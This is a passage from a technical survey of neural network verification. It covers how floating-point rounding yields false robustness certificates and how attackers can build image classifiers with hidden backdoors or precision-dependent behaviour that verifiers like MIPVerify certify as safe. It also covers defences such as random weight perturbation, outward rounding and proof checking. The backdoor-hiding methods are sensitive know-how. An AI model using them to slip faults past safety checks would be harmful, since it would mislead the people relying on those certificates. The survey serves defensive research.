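| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of these successes. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image from the second step, before any random changes. Some attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the edge.

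Jia and Rinard also tested the digits on CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify certified. CROWN's bounds are too loose to prove robustness when the margin is very small, so it issued no false certificates here. A complete verifier lacks this protection because it tightens its bounds until they are exact.

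### Does an error at the edge matter?

Rounding errors matter very little for the local robustness of an ordinary network. Each falsely certified image in this experiment would have failed verification if it had been darker by a factor of less than 0.0000001. A camera that records 256 levels per pixel works in steps of about 0.004 and could not register the difference. The choice of ε is also somewhat arbitrary, and it makes no difference to safety whether the nearest misclassified input lies at a distance of 0.1 or 0.1000001.

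The attacker also needs someone to rely on a certificate for an image the attacker picked. Engineers usually run a verifier before deployment, on inputs they choose themselves. An attacker could supply the image if a system verified each input as it arrived. MIPVerify is too slow for that, but some simpler methods are fast enough.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one of these fast methods, which computes a limit on how much the gap between two classes' scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the gap is larger than this limit times ε, the classification is robust. Here ε is a Euclidean distance rather than the largest change to any pixel. Murray had helped to write the program he tested. It computes with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network itself could make its certificates false.

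Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only with ε between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the networks' intended values of 0.141, 0.25 and 0.3. He found none at the intended values when he searched using only images with 256 levels per pixel. However, Murray points out that those certificates hold only because the rounding errors happen to be tiny, and the program never checks that they are.

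Rounding errors can be more serious in other cases. When Murray ran the same networks in half precision, which keeps only about three decimal digits, he found false certificates with ε as high as 0.009. Even a slight error in a bound could also hide a counterexample if a specification places its violations exactly at the edge, as in the competition's logic benchmark, where counterexamples allow no deviation from 0 or 1.

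Numerical problems inside a solver can also occur outside edge cases. Jia and Rinard cite a report that MIPVerify returned "not a number" for networks from which engineers had removed some of the weights. The Gurobi problem behind Marabou's perfect result in 2023 also arose without an attacker.

One precaution is to verify a slightly larger region than necessary, for example by proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin, and they are right that it is not a proof. Murray's measurements suggest that a small margin would cover the rounding in practice for a network that engineers trained themselves, but a margin does not protect against the second attacker.

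### When the attacker supplies the network

An attacker who supplies the network can design it to exploit rounding errors instead of searching for a borderline input. Jia and Rinard built a small network whose answer depended on a rounding difference. The verifier CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always active. Merging changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it produces different rounding from the network as it actually runs. CROWN certified the network, but they found inputs that the network misclassified in all five PyTorch programs they tested.

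In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a much more drastic fault. They added a backdoor, or hidden trigger, to an MNIST classifier so that it outputs the wrong digit whenever one corner pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the altered network scored 98.11% on the test images, the same as the original.

At ε = 0.1, an attacker can always brighten that pixel enough, so every test image has a counterexample and a correct verifier would report an error rate of 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

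The cause is the same kind of cancellation as in the 2^24 example, but with numbers large enough to cause rounding errors even in double precision. One neuron adds two huge numbers that cancel and a 1. The running network adds the 1 last, after the huge numbers cancel, so the 1 is kept. The solver processes the terms differently and loses the 1, so it treats the neuron as always zero and the backdoor as impossible. Both used double precision, so the mismatch did not come from a difference in precision. The solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all made this mistake on a minimal version of the network. Huge weights look suspicious, but the researchers showed that an attacker can disguise them.

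Ordinary attacks found this backdoor. PGD succeeded on more than 30% of the images, and another attack on more than 90%. When the researchers made the trigger slightly more complex, both attacks failed.

They also tried four other verifiers, without tuning them:

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurify | certified all 1,000 images it processed |
| nnenum | certified 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for the rest |
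| RefinePoly | certified 33 of 980 images, no verdict on the rest |
| ReluVal | found the error in the minimal network, could not read the full one |

Neurify's result may come from a separate bug, because some of its bounds were infinite or not numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* later retested the altered network on 100 images. MIPVerify, RefinePoly and MN-BaB missed the backdoor, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the double-precision version of β-CROWN caught it on every image. The paper explains that the attack targets numerical errors in optimization, while bound propagation produces ranges wide enough to include the hidden behavior.

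### A defence by small random changes

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing each weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This has little effect on ordinary networks. The original classifier kept its accuracy, and MIPVerify reported the same 4.38%.

In the altered network, the two huge numbers no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time the remainder is negative and permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but it no longer depends on the 1 lost to rounding, so the verifier can detect it. In a test on an altered network with a working backdoor, MIPVerify detected the fault on 98.3% of the images.

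A single try therefore exposes the backdoor about half the time, and ten independent tries would all miss it about one time in a thousand. The user can also approve and deploy the changed copy instead of the original. If the random changes have switched the backdoor off, the certificate for that copy is correct.

The defence works against this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible. They also considered running the verifier at higher precision than the network. An attacker could then hide a fault that appears only under the network's lower-precision rounding.

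Murray altered his three classifiers to carry large numbers that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For one of them, the program with exact fractions still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, but Murray found misclassified images within that distance for 24 of the certified images. For the other two networks, he refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%). These are minimum figures, since his search could have missed some. The certificates failed because the program's exact calculations described a network that does not round, while the real networks do.

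The risk from rounding therefore depends mostly on where the network comes from. For a manufacturer that verifies its own network, the risk is small compared with that from the software bugs described earlier. A regulator that receives a finished network from a manufacturer, or a manufacturer that buys one from a supplier, cannot assume that the weights are ordinary.

### Rounding outward

There is a standard way to make a verifier's own arithmetic safe. Instead of one rounded number, the program keeps an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up at every step. For the bound from the beginning of this section, the steps are:

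| Step | Ordinary rounding | Outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −2^24 − 1 | −2^24 | from −2^24 − 2 to −2^24 |
| add 2^24 | 0 | from −2 to 0 |
| add 0.5 | 0.5 | from −1.5 to 0.5 |

The final interval contains the true value, −0.5. Its lower end is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of issuing a false certificate. However, the bound is less precise and takes more computation.

PyRAT applies this idea to zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a central number plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Because neurons share these unknowns, a zonotope records how their values depend on one another, which plain intervals do not. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) states that the tool chooses the most pessimistic rounding for every operation, but that this mode runs only on CPUs and users can turn it off for speed.

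According to Tsao and Talbot, PyRAT's guarantee of floating-point soundness does not cover its graphics-card version, which relies on PyTorch and so cannot control the direction of rounding. The tool's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* is easy to misread on this point because it mentions floating-point soundness and, a few sentences later, fast computation on graphics cards for larger ReLU networks. Anyone who relies on a PyRAT certificate needs to know which mode produced it.

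Graphics cards can round outward if developers write the code for it. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier, GPUPoly, that does this. It performs every calculation on intervals, so its developers could not use existing libraries. Even so, GPUPoly proved the robustness of a network with 34 layers and about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

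The loss of precision can be a bigger problem than speed. Murray ran GPUPoly on five networks in both double and single precision. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly and GPUPoly certified.

| Images | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.26% | 0.02% |
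| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% |

In double precision, GPUPoly lost no certificates when it accounted for rounding. In single precision, the outward rounding accumulates from layer to layer until the bounds are almost useless. (Murray was comparing GPUPoly with his own tool, but these figures are for the version of GPUPoly that its developers supply.) A verifier that rounds outward therefore needs double precision, even if that makes it slower.

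Most leading tools do not round outward. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume both their own calculations and the network's are exact.

### Exact solvers and constraint programming

Outward rounding is easiest to add to bound propagation. Tools that use a mixed-integer solver also depend on that solver's arithmetic. Exact solvers avoid rounding by working with fractions, but the verifier would have to derive the constraints exactly too, and Jia and Rinard doubted that these solvers could handle the amount of computation in a neural network. They thought a conservative solver, which rounds in the safe direction, was more practical.

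The method in Murray's paper needs an upper bound on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Computing these bounds with exact fractions took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead used double precision, tracked the largest possible rounding error and added it to the result. This took 19.5 seconds, and the two sets of bounds agreed to about ten digits.

Tsao and Talbot built JET, a complete verifier with outward rounding that runs on ordinary processors and graphics cards. It uses constraint programming. Every variable in the network starts with an interval, and every equation narrows the intervals of the variables in it. For x = y + z, the ranges of y and z limit x, and the ranges of x and z also limit y. JET can therefore narrow intervals backward from the output condition as well as forward from the input. When narrowing is not enough, JET splits the input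 region, as in branch and bound.

The test of JET used nine of the 100 queries in the 2025 logic benchmark, with five minutes per query. The other tools ran with their opening attacks switched off.

| Tool | Correct | False "unsat" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, safe mode on a processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT on a graphics card | 1 | 2 | 6 |
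| α,β-CROWN on a processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN on a graphics card | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Tsao and Talbot attribute the false verdicts to rounding, but they did not trace the errors to their source. Rounding is a plausible cause because the benchmark's counterexamples are at isolated points, but a bug could have produced the same results. In the 2025 competition, where the attacks were enabled, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries correctly.

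The table is better evidence of the drawbacks of safe arithmetic. JET and PyRAT's safe mode made no errors, but together they settled only three of the nine queries, all small. JET never returned "unsat", so the test shows that it can find counterexamples but not yet that it can prove anything on this benchmark. Its developers blame the many simple constraints it breaks a network into and the looseness of plain intervals. PyRAT loses time because the processor has to keep switching rounding direction.

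Engineers can also remove rounding errors from the network instead of protecting the verifier against them. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the neurons' values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, the program can correct small errors by moving each result to the nearest allowed value, and the network and the verifier then agree exactly. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are the extreme case, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete. However, engineers would have to design and train the network this way from the start, and researchers know much less about making such networks robust.

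## Does a certificate for the mathematical network hold for the one that runs?

A verifier that rounds outward computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's exact output. The machine that runs the network computes a rounded output, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of additions. Either can change when a company moves the network to another processor or updates a software library. The order can change even on the same machine when the machine processes more inputs at a time.

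In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain everything the deployed network can output. The researchers argue that no leading verifier they know of is practically sound.

### The deployed verification problem

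The usual specification requires h(x) > 0 for all x in C, where h is a function on real numbers. The deployed verification problem replaces h with what the machine computes:

for all x in C and every execution e that the environment allows, h_e(x) > 0

An execution e specifies the number format, the order of additions in every layer, and any other detail of the computation that the hardware or software determines. A tightly controlled environment may allow only one execution, but a graphics card may allow many, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs on two runs.

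There are too many possible executions to check one by one. If a + b and b + a count as the same, there are 3 ways to add three numbers and more than 34 million ways to add ten, and a neuron may add hundreds.

### One sum in two orders

Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, shows the problem with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1. Suppose a network computes this sum, then subtracts 2^53 and finally subtracts 1 to get h. The exact value of h is 1. In double precision, the result depends on the order of the first two additions:

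| Order of the sum | Computed sum | Computed h | Interval for h with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 1 | exactly 1 |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | −1 | −1 to 3 |

A verifier that adds in the first order proves h > 0 without any rounding error, so its certificate is true of the mathematical network. But a machine that adds in the second order rounds away each 1 and outputs −1.

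If the verifier also uses the second order, its interval contains the machine's answer and the verdict is "unknown". Matching the machine's order always produces an interval that contains its answer. At each step the machine rounds some number between the ends of the verifier's interval, and the verifier rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, so the machine's rounded number cannot fall outside. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds hold for the running network if the order of operations is known and the verifier follows it, and that they can fail otherwise.

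Using higher precision in the verifier doesn't help. In double precision, the verifier correctly computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the sum from the previous section, as 1, but a network running in single precision still gets 0.

### Networks that react to their environment

The researchers altered an MNIST classifier so that its behavior depends on where it runs. With the same weights, it classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% (11 of 10,000) in the other. Random guessing would get about 1,000 right, so the second result is much more than a loss of accuracy.

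They also made networks whose behavior depends on the order of additions, some easier for a verifier to catch than others, and tried ten verifier configurations. All ten caught the easiest ordering case but missed the hardest one and the precision case.

In the hardest ordering case, none of the environments the researchers tried triggered the hidden behavior, so the certificates for that network were wrong only about executions that no tested machine produced. The case shows that the verifiers are not practically sound, but it provides little evidence about the danger to a user today.

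The precision case is more realistic, since companies often deploy a network in a smaller format than the one they trained it in. A buyer could still catch this network by running the test images on the machine that will run it, where its score of 0.11% would be obvious. That check would fail if the fault also needed a trigger in the input, like the bright corner pixel in the previous section. A buyer who does not trust the supplier therefore needs a certificate for the network in its actual environment, even if the network tests well there and has a certificate for its mathematical version.

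### The implementation gap in ordinary networks

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified network and the one that runs. Verifiers usually read an ONNX file converted from the original program. Researchers usually assume in their papers that a guarantee for the file extends to the program, although nothing translates the guarantee back.

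The ONNX format does not fix the order of operations, and its documentation describes convolution in one sentence without a formula. The software that runs the file chooses the unspecified details. It may switch between several convolution algorithms on a graphics card, merge neighboring layers to save time, or use a mathematical library that rounds functions such as tanh differently from other libraries. An ONNX working group has begun to write a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

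To show that such differences matter, Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when the same training run was repeated on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image recognition pipeline. Both figures overstate the problem for a certificate, because the first includes differences in training, which produce different weights, and the second includes camera noise.

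Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated networks from the 2022 competition into C code and ran the known counterexamples on it. For 206 of 208 false specifications, at least one counterexample still violated the specification. None did for the other two, which had five and six known counterexamples. So the gap changes verdicts for ordinary networks too, but rarely, and presumably only where the output was already very close to the limit.

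Some properties hold with no margin anywhere, so rounding can break them. The activation function SoftSign computes x/(1 + |x|), which increases with x. In single precision, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375. For the slightly larger input 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but the format cannot store that number and rounds it up to about 16.0000038. The output then falls to 0.93749994. A network proved monotonic, like those in the benchmark on aircraft parts, could violate that property by a similar amount when it runs. A drop of 0.00000006 would not matter to a maintenance engineer, and a specification that tolerates a small decrease avoids the problem.

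For a manufacturer's own network, changing the number format is the bigger concern. Specialized hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit floating-point numbers. Their rounding errors are thousands of times larger than those in single precision, so a certificate for the single-precision network is weak evidence about the lower-precision version.

Jia and Rinard warned in 2020 that there were few ways to get sound results, especially on accelerated hardware. Several methods now address the running network directly, by bounding its rounding error, verifying the program itself, or changing the deployment so that less can vary.

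### Allowing for every order at once

A bound on the rounding error can cover every order without listing them. Suppose a neuron adds n products. Standard error analysis says that the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

in whatever order the machine adds them. (Products extremely close to zero need a further, tiny allowance.) Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 in single precision. With 784 products, the factor in front is about 0.005%. In half precision, where u is 2^−11, it is 47%.

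Murray builds a certification method on this bound. The method he started from, described in the previous section, compares the gap between two classes' scores with L·ε, where L limits how fast the gap can change. The new check is

computed gap at x − L·ε − (E1 + E2) > 0

E1 bounds the effect of rounding at x itself, and E2 bounds it at every input within ε of x. The check needs both because L applies only to exact arithmetic. Rounding can make the computed scores jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no limit of this kind exists for the running network. The proof therefore starts with the computed gap at x and subtracts E1 to get a lower bound on the exact gap there. It then subtracts L·ε to bound the exact gap at the other input, and E2 to bound the computed gap at that input. The method also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format during the computation.

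If an input passes the check, the network assigns the same class to it and to every input within ε that the format can store, on any machine that follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. The check rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. It also certified nothing at the intended values of ε for the three networks he had altered to amplify rounding, as a buyer would want for a network from an untrusted supplier.

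The table shows the drop in certified accuracy for six networks in single precision. Each figure is the share of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the method certified.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
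| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The last column is for engineers who certify a network before deployment. They can also run the network in double precision and measure how much rounding has changed the values. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case estimate.

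Without the measurements, five of the six networks lose few certificates, but the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, while L·ε grows only with ε, and the CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as ε. The network for 62 character classes has a ratio of about 35 and loses less than one percentage point. Both networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the difference.

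Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation of up to about three minutes per network. The smallest of the image networks has 216,000 parameters, and the deepest have twelve hidden layers. All are fully connected ReLU networks trained to keep L small, so users cannot apply the method to just any existing network. The method certified nothing in half precision. It also does not cover smooth activation functions, merged operations or the special arithmetic of many accelerators, and those are among the main sources of the implementation gap.

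Mixed-integer programming can also allow for rounding. FMIPVerify represents the network's floating-point behavior with intervals of real numbers and passes the resulting constraints to a solver. In principle, this encoding can follow a network's behavior more closely than a single limit L, but it takes much more computation. Murray notes that its developers evaluated it on digits and clothing images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his. The problems from the previous section also apply here unless the solver guards against its own rounding.

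Szász has since worked on verifiers that handle changes in the order of additions. In February 2026, Szász reported that two new tools, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, can bound the hidden behavior in the environment-sensitive networks, and that no other verifier can. The work was still being prepared for publication, and the announcement did not include network sizes or running times.

### Verifying the program itself

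A natural way to address differences between the program and the mathematical network is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code. They follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic and take the order of operations from the code.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each task is a C program that accepts any input in a given region, runs the network and reaches an error line if the output breaks the condition. The tool must either prove that no input leads to that line or find one that does. The researchers chose tasks whose answers they could establish in advance, for example by trying every possible input of a function with one variable. For the tasks from the neural network competition, though, they relied on the competing verifiers to establish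 which specifications hold. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task.

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False certificates | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

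On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo issued false certificates. Ten of the 34 programs it declared safe were unsafe, which is a poor record even though all ten were networks translated from logical formulas.

Many of the false alarms came from mathematical functions such as tanh, whose code the tools did not have. When the researchers supplied the code from one standard library, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on these tasks. CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had solved almost none of these tasks before, produced new verdicts, but most of them were wrong.

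Scale is the main obstacle. The tools did best on single layers, where the average tool solved 42% of the tasks, but the average was below 10% in every category of whole networks. In one category, the networks had two main layers of 4 to 24 neurons each, and ESBMC could prove safety only for networks with 4 neurons per layer. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks from a reinforcement learning benchmark in the neural network competition, and the other seven tools solved none. Cordeiro and colleagues consider testing more effective than these tools at present.

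Software verifiers also have soundness bugs. When the researchers ran old versions of ESBMC on the same tasks, they found that "safe" verdicts rose sharply in the 2022 and 2023 versions, and many were false. An error in one of ESBMC's algorithms had gone unnoticed until they released the first version of this benchmark. Wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version. The 2025 version solved more tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114. All the researchers work on ESBMC, which makes their account of its errors more credible but is also a reason to want an outside comparison of the tools.

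A correct proof of this kind covers only the C program as written, with the mathematical library the tool assumed, and does not extend to a different library or a version of the network for graphics cards. It is best suited to projects where engineers generate C code from the network and compile that same code for the device.

### Removing the variation

Engineers can also make the order of additions irrelevant by quantizing the network, which means converting its weights and values to a small set of fixed steps, often stored as 8-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number exceeds the available range. Quantization is already popular because it makes networks smaller and faster.

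The quantized network is a new network, however, and needs its own certificate. The small example network with the constant 2.00005 satisfies y > 0 by only 0.00005. If quantization rounds every number to a multiple of 1/256, the constant becomes 2 and every machine computes an output of exactly 0 at (1, 0). The specification then fails, so the original certificate does not hold for the quantized network.

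Verifiers for real-valued networks generally can't check the quantized version directly, because the quantized network also rounds values to fixed steps. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode this rounding in a mixed-integer program, so that a proof applies to the bits an integer processor produces. They developed the method for control systems whose processors support only integer arithmetic. It solved many more problems than earlier methods, which passed a bit-level encoding to an SMT solver, and took about a tenth of the time on problems both could solve. The guarantee is exact for the encoded arithmetic, but mixed-integer programs become slow to solve as networks grow.

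Another possibility, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) work on, is to prove that a quantized network gives the same classifications as the floating-point original. According to Murray, their analysis treats both networks as running in exact arithmetic. Rounding in the original could therefore still cause the two networks to classify an input differently, although this should happen only when two classes are almost tied.

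If a network has to stay in floating point, engineers can make every run identical. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that always add in the same order, and a training method that records rounding decisions so that another graphics card can repeat them. Both slow computation and take engineering effort. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out a library's order of additions when the manufacturer doesn't document it. *TAO* instead lets results vary and accepts an output if every operation stays within a rounding tolerance. It traces any dispute to a single operation. This check can show that a provider ran the agreed network, but a network built to react to ordinary rounding differences might pass, since each of its operations would be within tolerance.

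A fixed order of operations makes the positive result from *No Soundness in the Real World* usable. A verifier that rounds outward and follows the same order gives bounds that hold for the running network, and this requires no new theory. Giving up fast parallel arithmetic may slow large image classifiers on graphics cards too much, but it would matter very little for a controller like ACAS Xu. Each of its networks has about 13,000 parameters, so a processor that performs 100 million multiplications per second, one after another, would finish a run in about a tenth of a millisecond. The compiler must also preserve the order, because some speed settings allow it to rearrange additions. The certificate then applies to one combination of network, compiler settings, library and processor, and an update to any of them could invalidate it even if the weights stay the same.

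## Can each verdict carry a proof that a simpler program can check?

Fixing the compiler, library and processor makes it clear which network a certificate describes, but the user still has to trust the verifier that issued it. A user can check a "sat" verdict by running the network once, but an "unsat" verdict usually comes with no evidence.

A verifier can record its reasoning in a proof certificate as evidence for its verdict. A separate program, the checker, then checks each recorded step. The checker doesn't search for anything, so it can be much shorter and simpler than the verifier. Solvers for logical formulas commonly produce such proofs. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the practice to neural networks. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs.

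Proofs of "unsat" verdicts probably can't always be short. A counterexample for an ACAS Xu network is five numbers, but Isac and colleagues point out that if every true "unsat" verdict had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and most computer scientists expect that they aren't.

### Adding up inequalities

The proofs use a result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. Take a list of inequalities, each of which requires a weighted sum of some variables to be at most a given number. Exactly one of two things is then true. Either some values of the variables satisfy the whole list, or there is a way to multiply each inequality by a number that is zero or positive, add up the results, and arrive at an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. If the list is Av ≤ b, the multipliers w in the second case satisfy

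w ≥ 0, wA = 0, wb < 0

Such multipliers rule out a solution because adding up true inequalities cannot produce a false one. The lemma also guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list has no solution, so a verifier can always provide them.

Take the two-neuron network from the first section with the constant 3.5. A counterexample needs y ≤ 0, so h1 + h2 would have to be at least 3.5. Adding the two triangle relaxations gave h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, and since x1 is at most 1, the sum is at most 3. The same argument as a Farkas proof looks like this:

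| Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2·h1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 (first relaxation) | 1 | 2·h1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 |
| 2·h2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 2 (second relaxation) | 1 | 2·h2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |
| x1 ≤ 1 (input region) | 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| −h1 − h2 ≤ −3.5 (violation) | 2 | −2·h1 − 2·h2 ≤ −7 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −1 |

The multipliers 1, 1, 2 and 2 are the proof. However the verifier found them, the checker only has to confirm that none of them is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number on the right is below zero.

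With the constant 2.5, the last inequality becomes −h1 − h2 ≤ −2.5 and the sum is 0 ≤ 1, which is true and so proves nothing. No other multipliers would give a contradiction, because the relaxed problem has a solution. The verifier has to split the problem into cases, and the proof has to cover each one.

### The ranges need proofs too

The first two inequalities in the table hold only because the input z of each neuron lies between −2 and 2. Suppose a bug made the verifier compute a range of −0.8 to 0.8. The relaxations would then give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.8, which is at most 1.8. In the network with the constant 1.9, a violation needs h1 + h2 to be at least 1.9, so the same multipliers would produce a contradiction and appear to prove a false specification. The multipliers would pass the check because the error is in the inequalities they combine.

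A complete proof therefore also has to justify the ranges. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025; PWL stands for piecewise linear) describes a second type of certificate for this purpose. Its multipliers combine known inequalities into a new inequality instead of a contradiction. For the first neuron, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives z ≤ 2.

In a deeper network, each layer's ranges depend on the relaxations in earlier layers, which in turn depend on the ranges there. Each of n neurons has a lower and an upper bound, and each bound may need a multiplier for every neuron's equation, so the ranges alone can take up to 2n² numbers. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is 180,000 numbers, which are easy to store. For 100,000 neurons, it is 20 billion, or 160 gigabytes in double precision, before the verifier has split anything. Stable neurons and sparse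 layers reduce the total. A checker could also recompute simple ranges itself, which saves storage but makes the checker slower and more complicated.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues built their method into Marabou, a verifier based on the simplex algorithm. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each split on a neuron is a node with one branch for the active case and one for the inactive case, and each leaf contains a contradiction. For the constant 2.5, the tree has three leaves, one for each piece that branch and bound proved in the first section.

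Marabou's proof vectors differ slightly from the multipliers in the table. They combine the network's equations, and the checker uses the range of each variable to compute the largest value the combination could take. Any solution would make the combination zero, so if the largest value is below zero, no solution exists. This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers because, if a variable doesn't cancel completely, the checker uses its range to account for what is left. In the form with wA = 0, the slightest rounding error in a multiplier can make the check fail.

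During its search, a verifier may tighten the bounds it derives many thousands of times. Storing a proof for each step would use too much memory, and most of the steps play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou instead keeps two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou rewrites that bound's vector to refer directly to the limits set by the query and the splits.

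Some bounds do not follow from the equations alone. In the leaf where the first neuron is inactive, for example, h2 ≤ 2 follows from z ≤ 2 only because h2 = ReLU(z). Marabou records such a step as a lemma, which consists of a proof vector for the known bound and the name of the rule used to derive the new one. The checker has a fixed list of rules and rejects any lemma that uses a rule not on it.

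The checker confirms that every split in the tree has both branches, every lemma follows a permitted rule, and every leaf ends in a contradiction. If a verifier lost half of a split, as the one at the end of the first section did, its proof would be missing a branch and the checker would reject it.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as "unsat". Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the query. The true overhead is probably higher, because the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0*, a 2024 description of the tool, still lists proof production as compatible with only some of its features and mentions that a more precise checker was under development.

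The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed on 77 of them, or about one in 19,000. Those failures still affected 16 of the 113 queries. The researchers passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right and only the recorded proofs were faulty, probably because of rounding. This shows that a verdict may be true even when its proof fails the check. The result also suggests using a fast verifier for most of a query and a slower, more exact solver for the few pieces that fail.

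Marabou simplifies each query before it starts searching, and the proofs did not cover this step. A mistake in the simplification would produce a valid proof about the wrong query. Such bugs do occur, as in the faulty simplification routine described at the end of the first section.

### Making the proofs smaller

A tree with thousands of leaves, each with its own vector, takes up a lot of memory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that an average ACAS Xu proof contained 302,021 vectors. Each vector has an entry for every equation in the query, roughly 600 for ACAS Xu, so storing the vectors in full would take about 1.5 gigabytes. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

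Many of the lemmas in these proofs were unnecessary. The first method for removing them starts from the contradiction in each leaf and works backward, marking every lemma that the contradiction depends on, directly or indirectly. It then deletes the rest.

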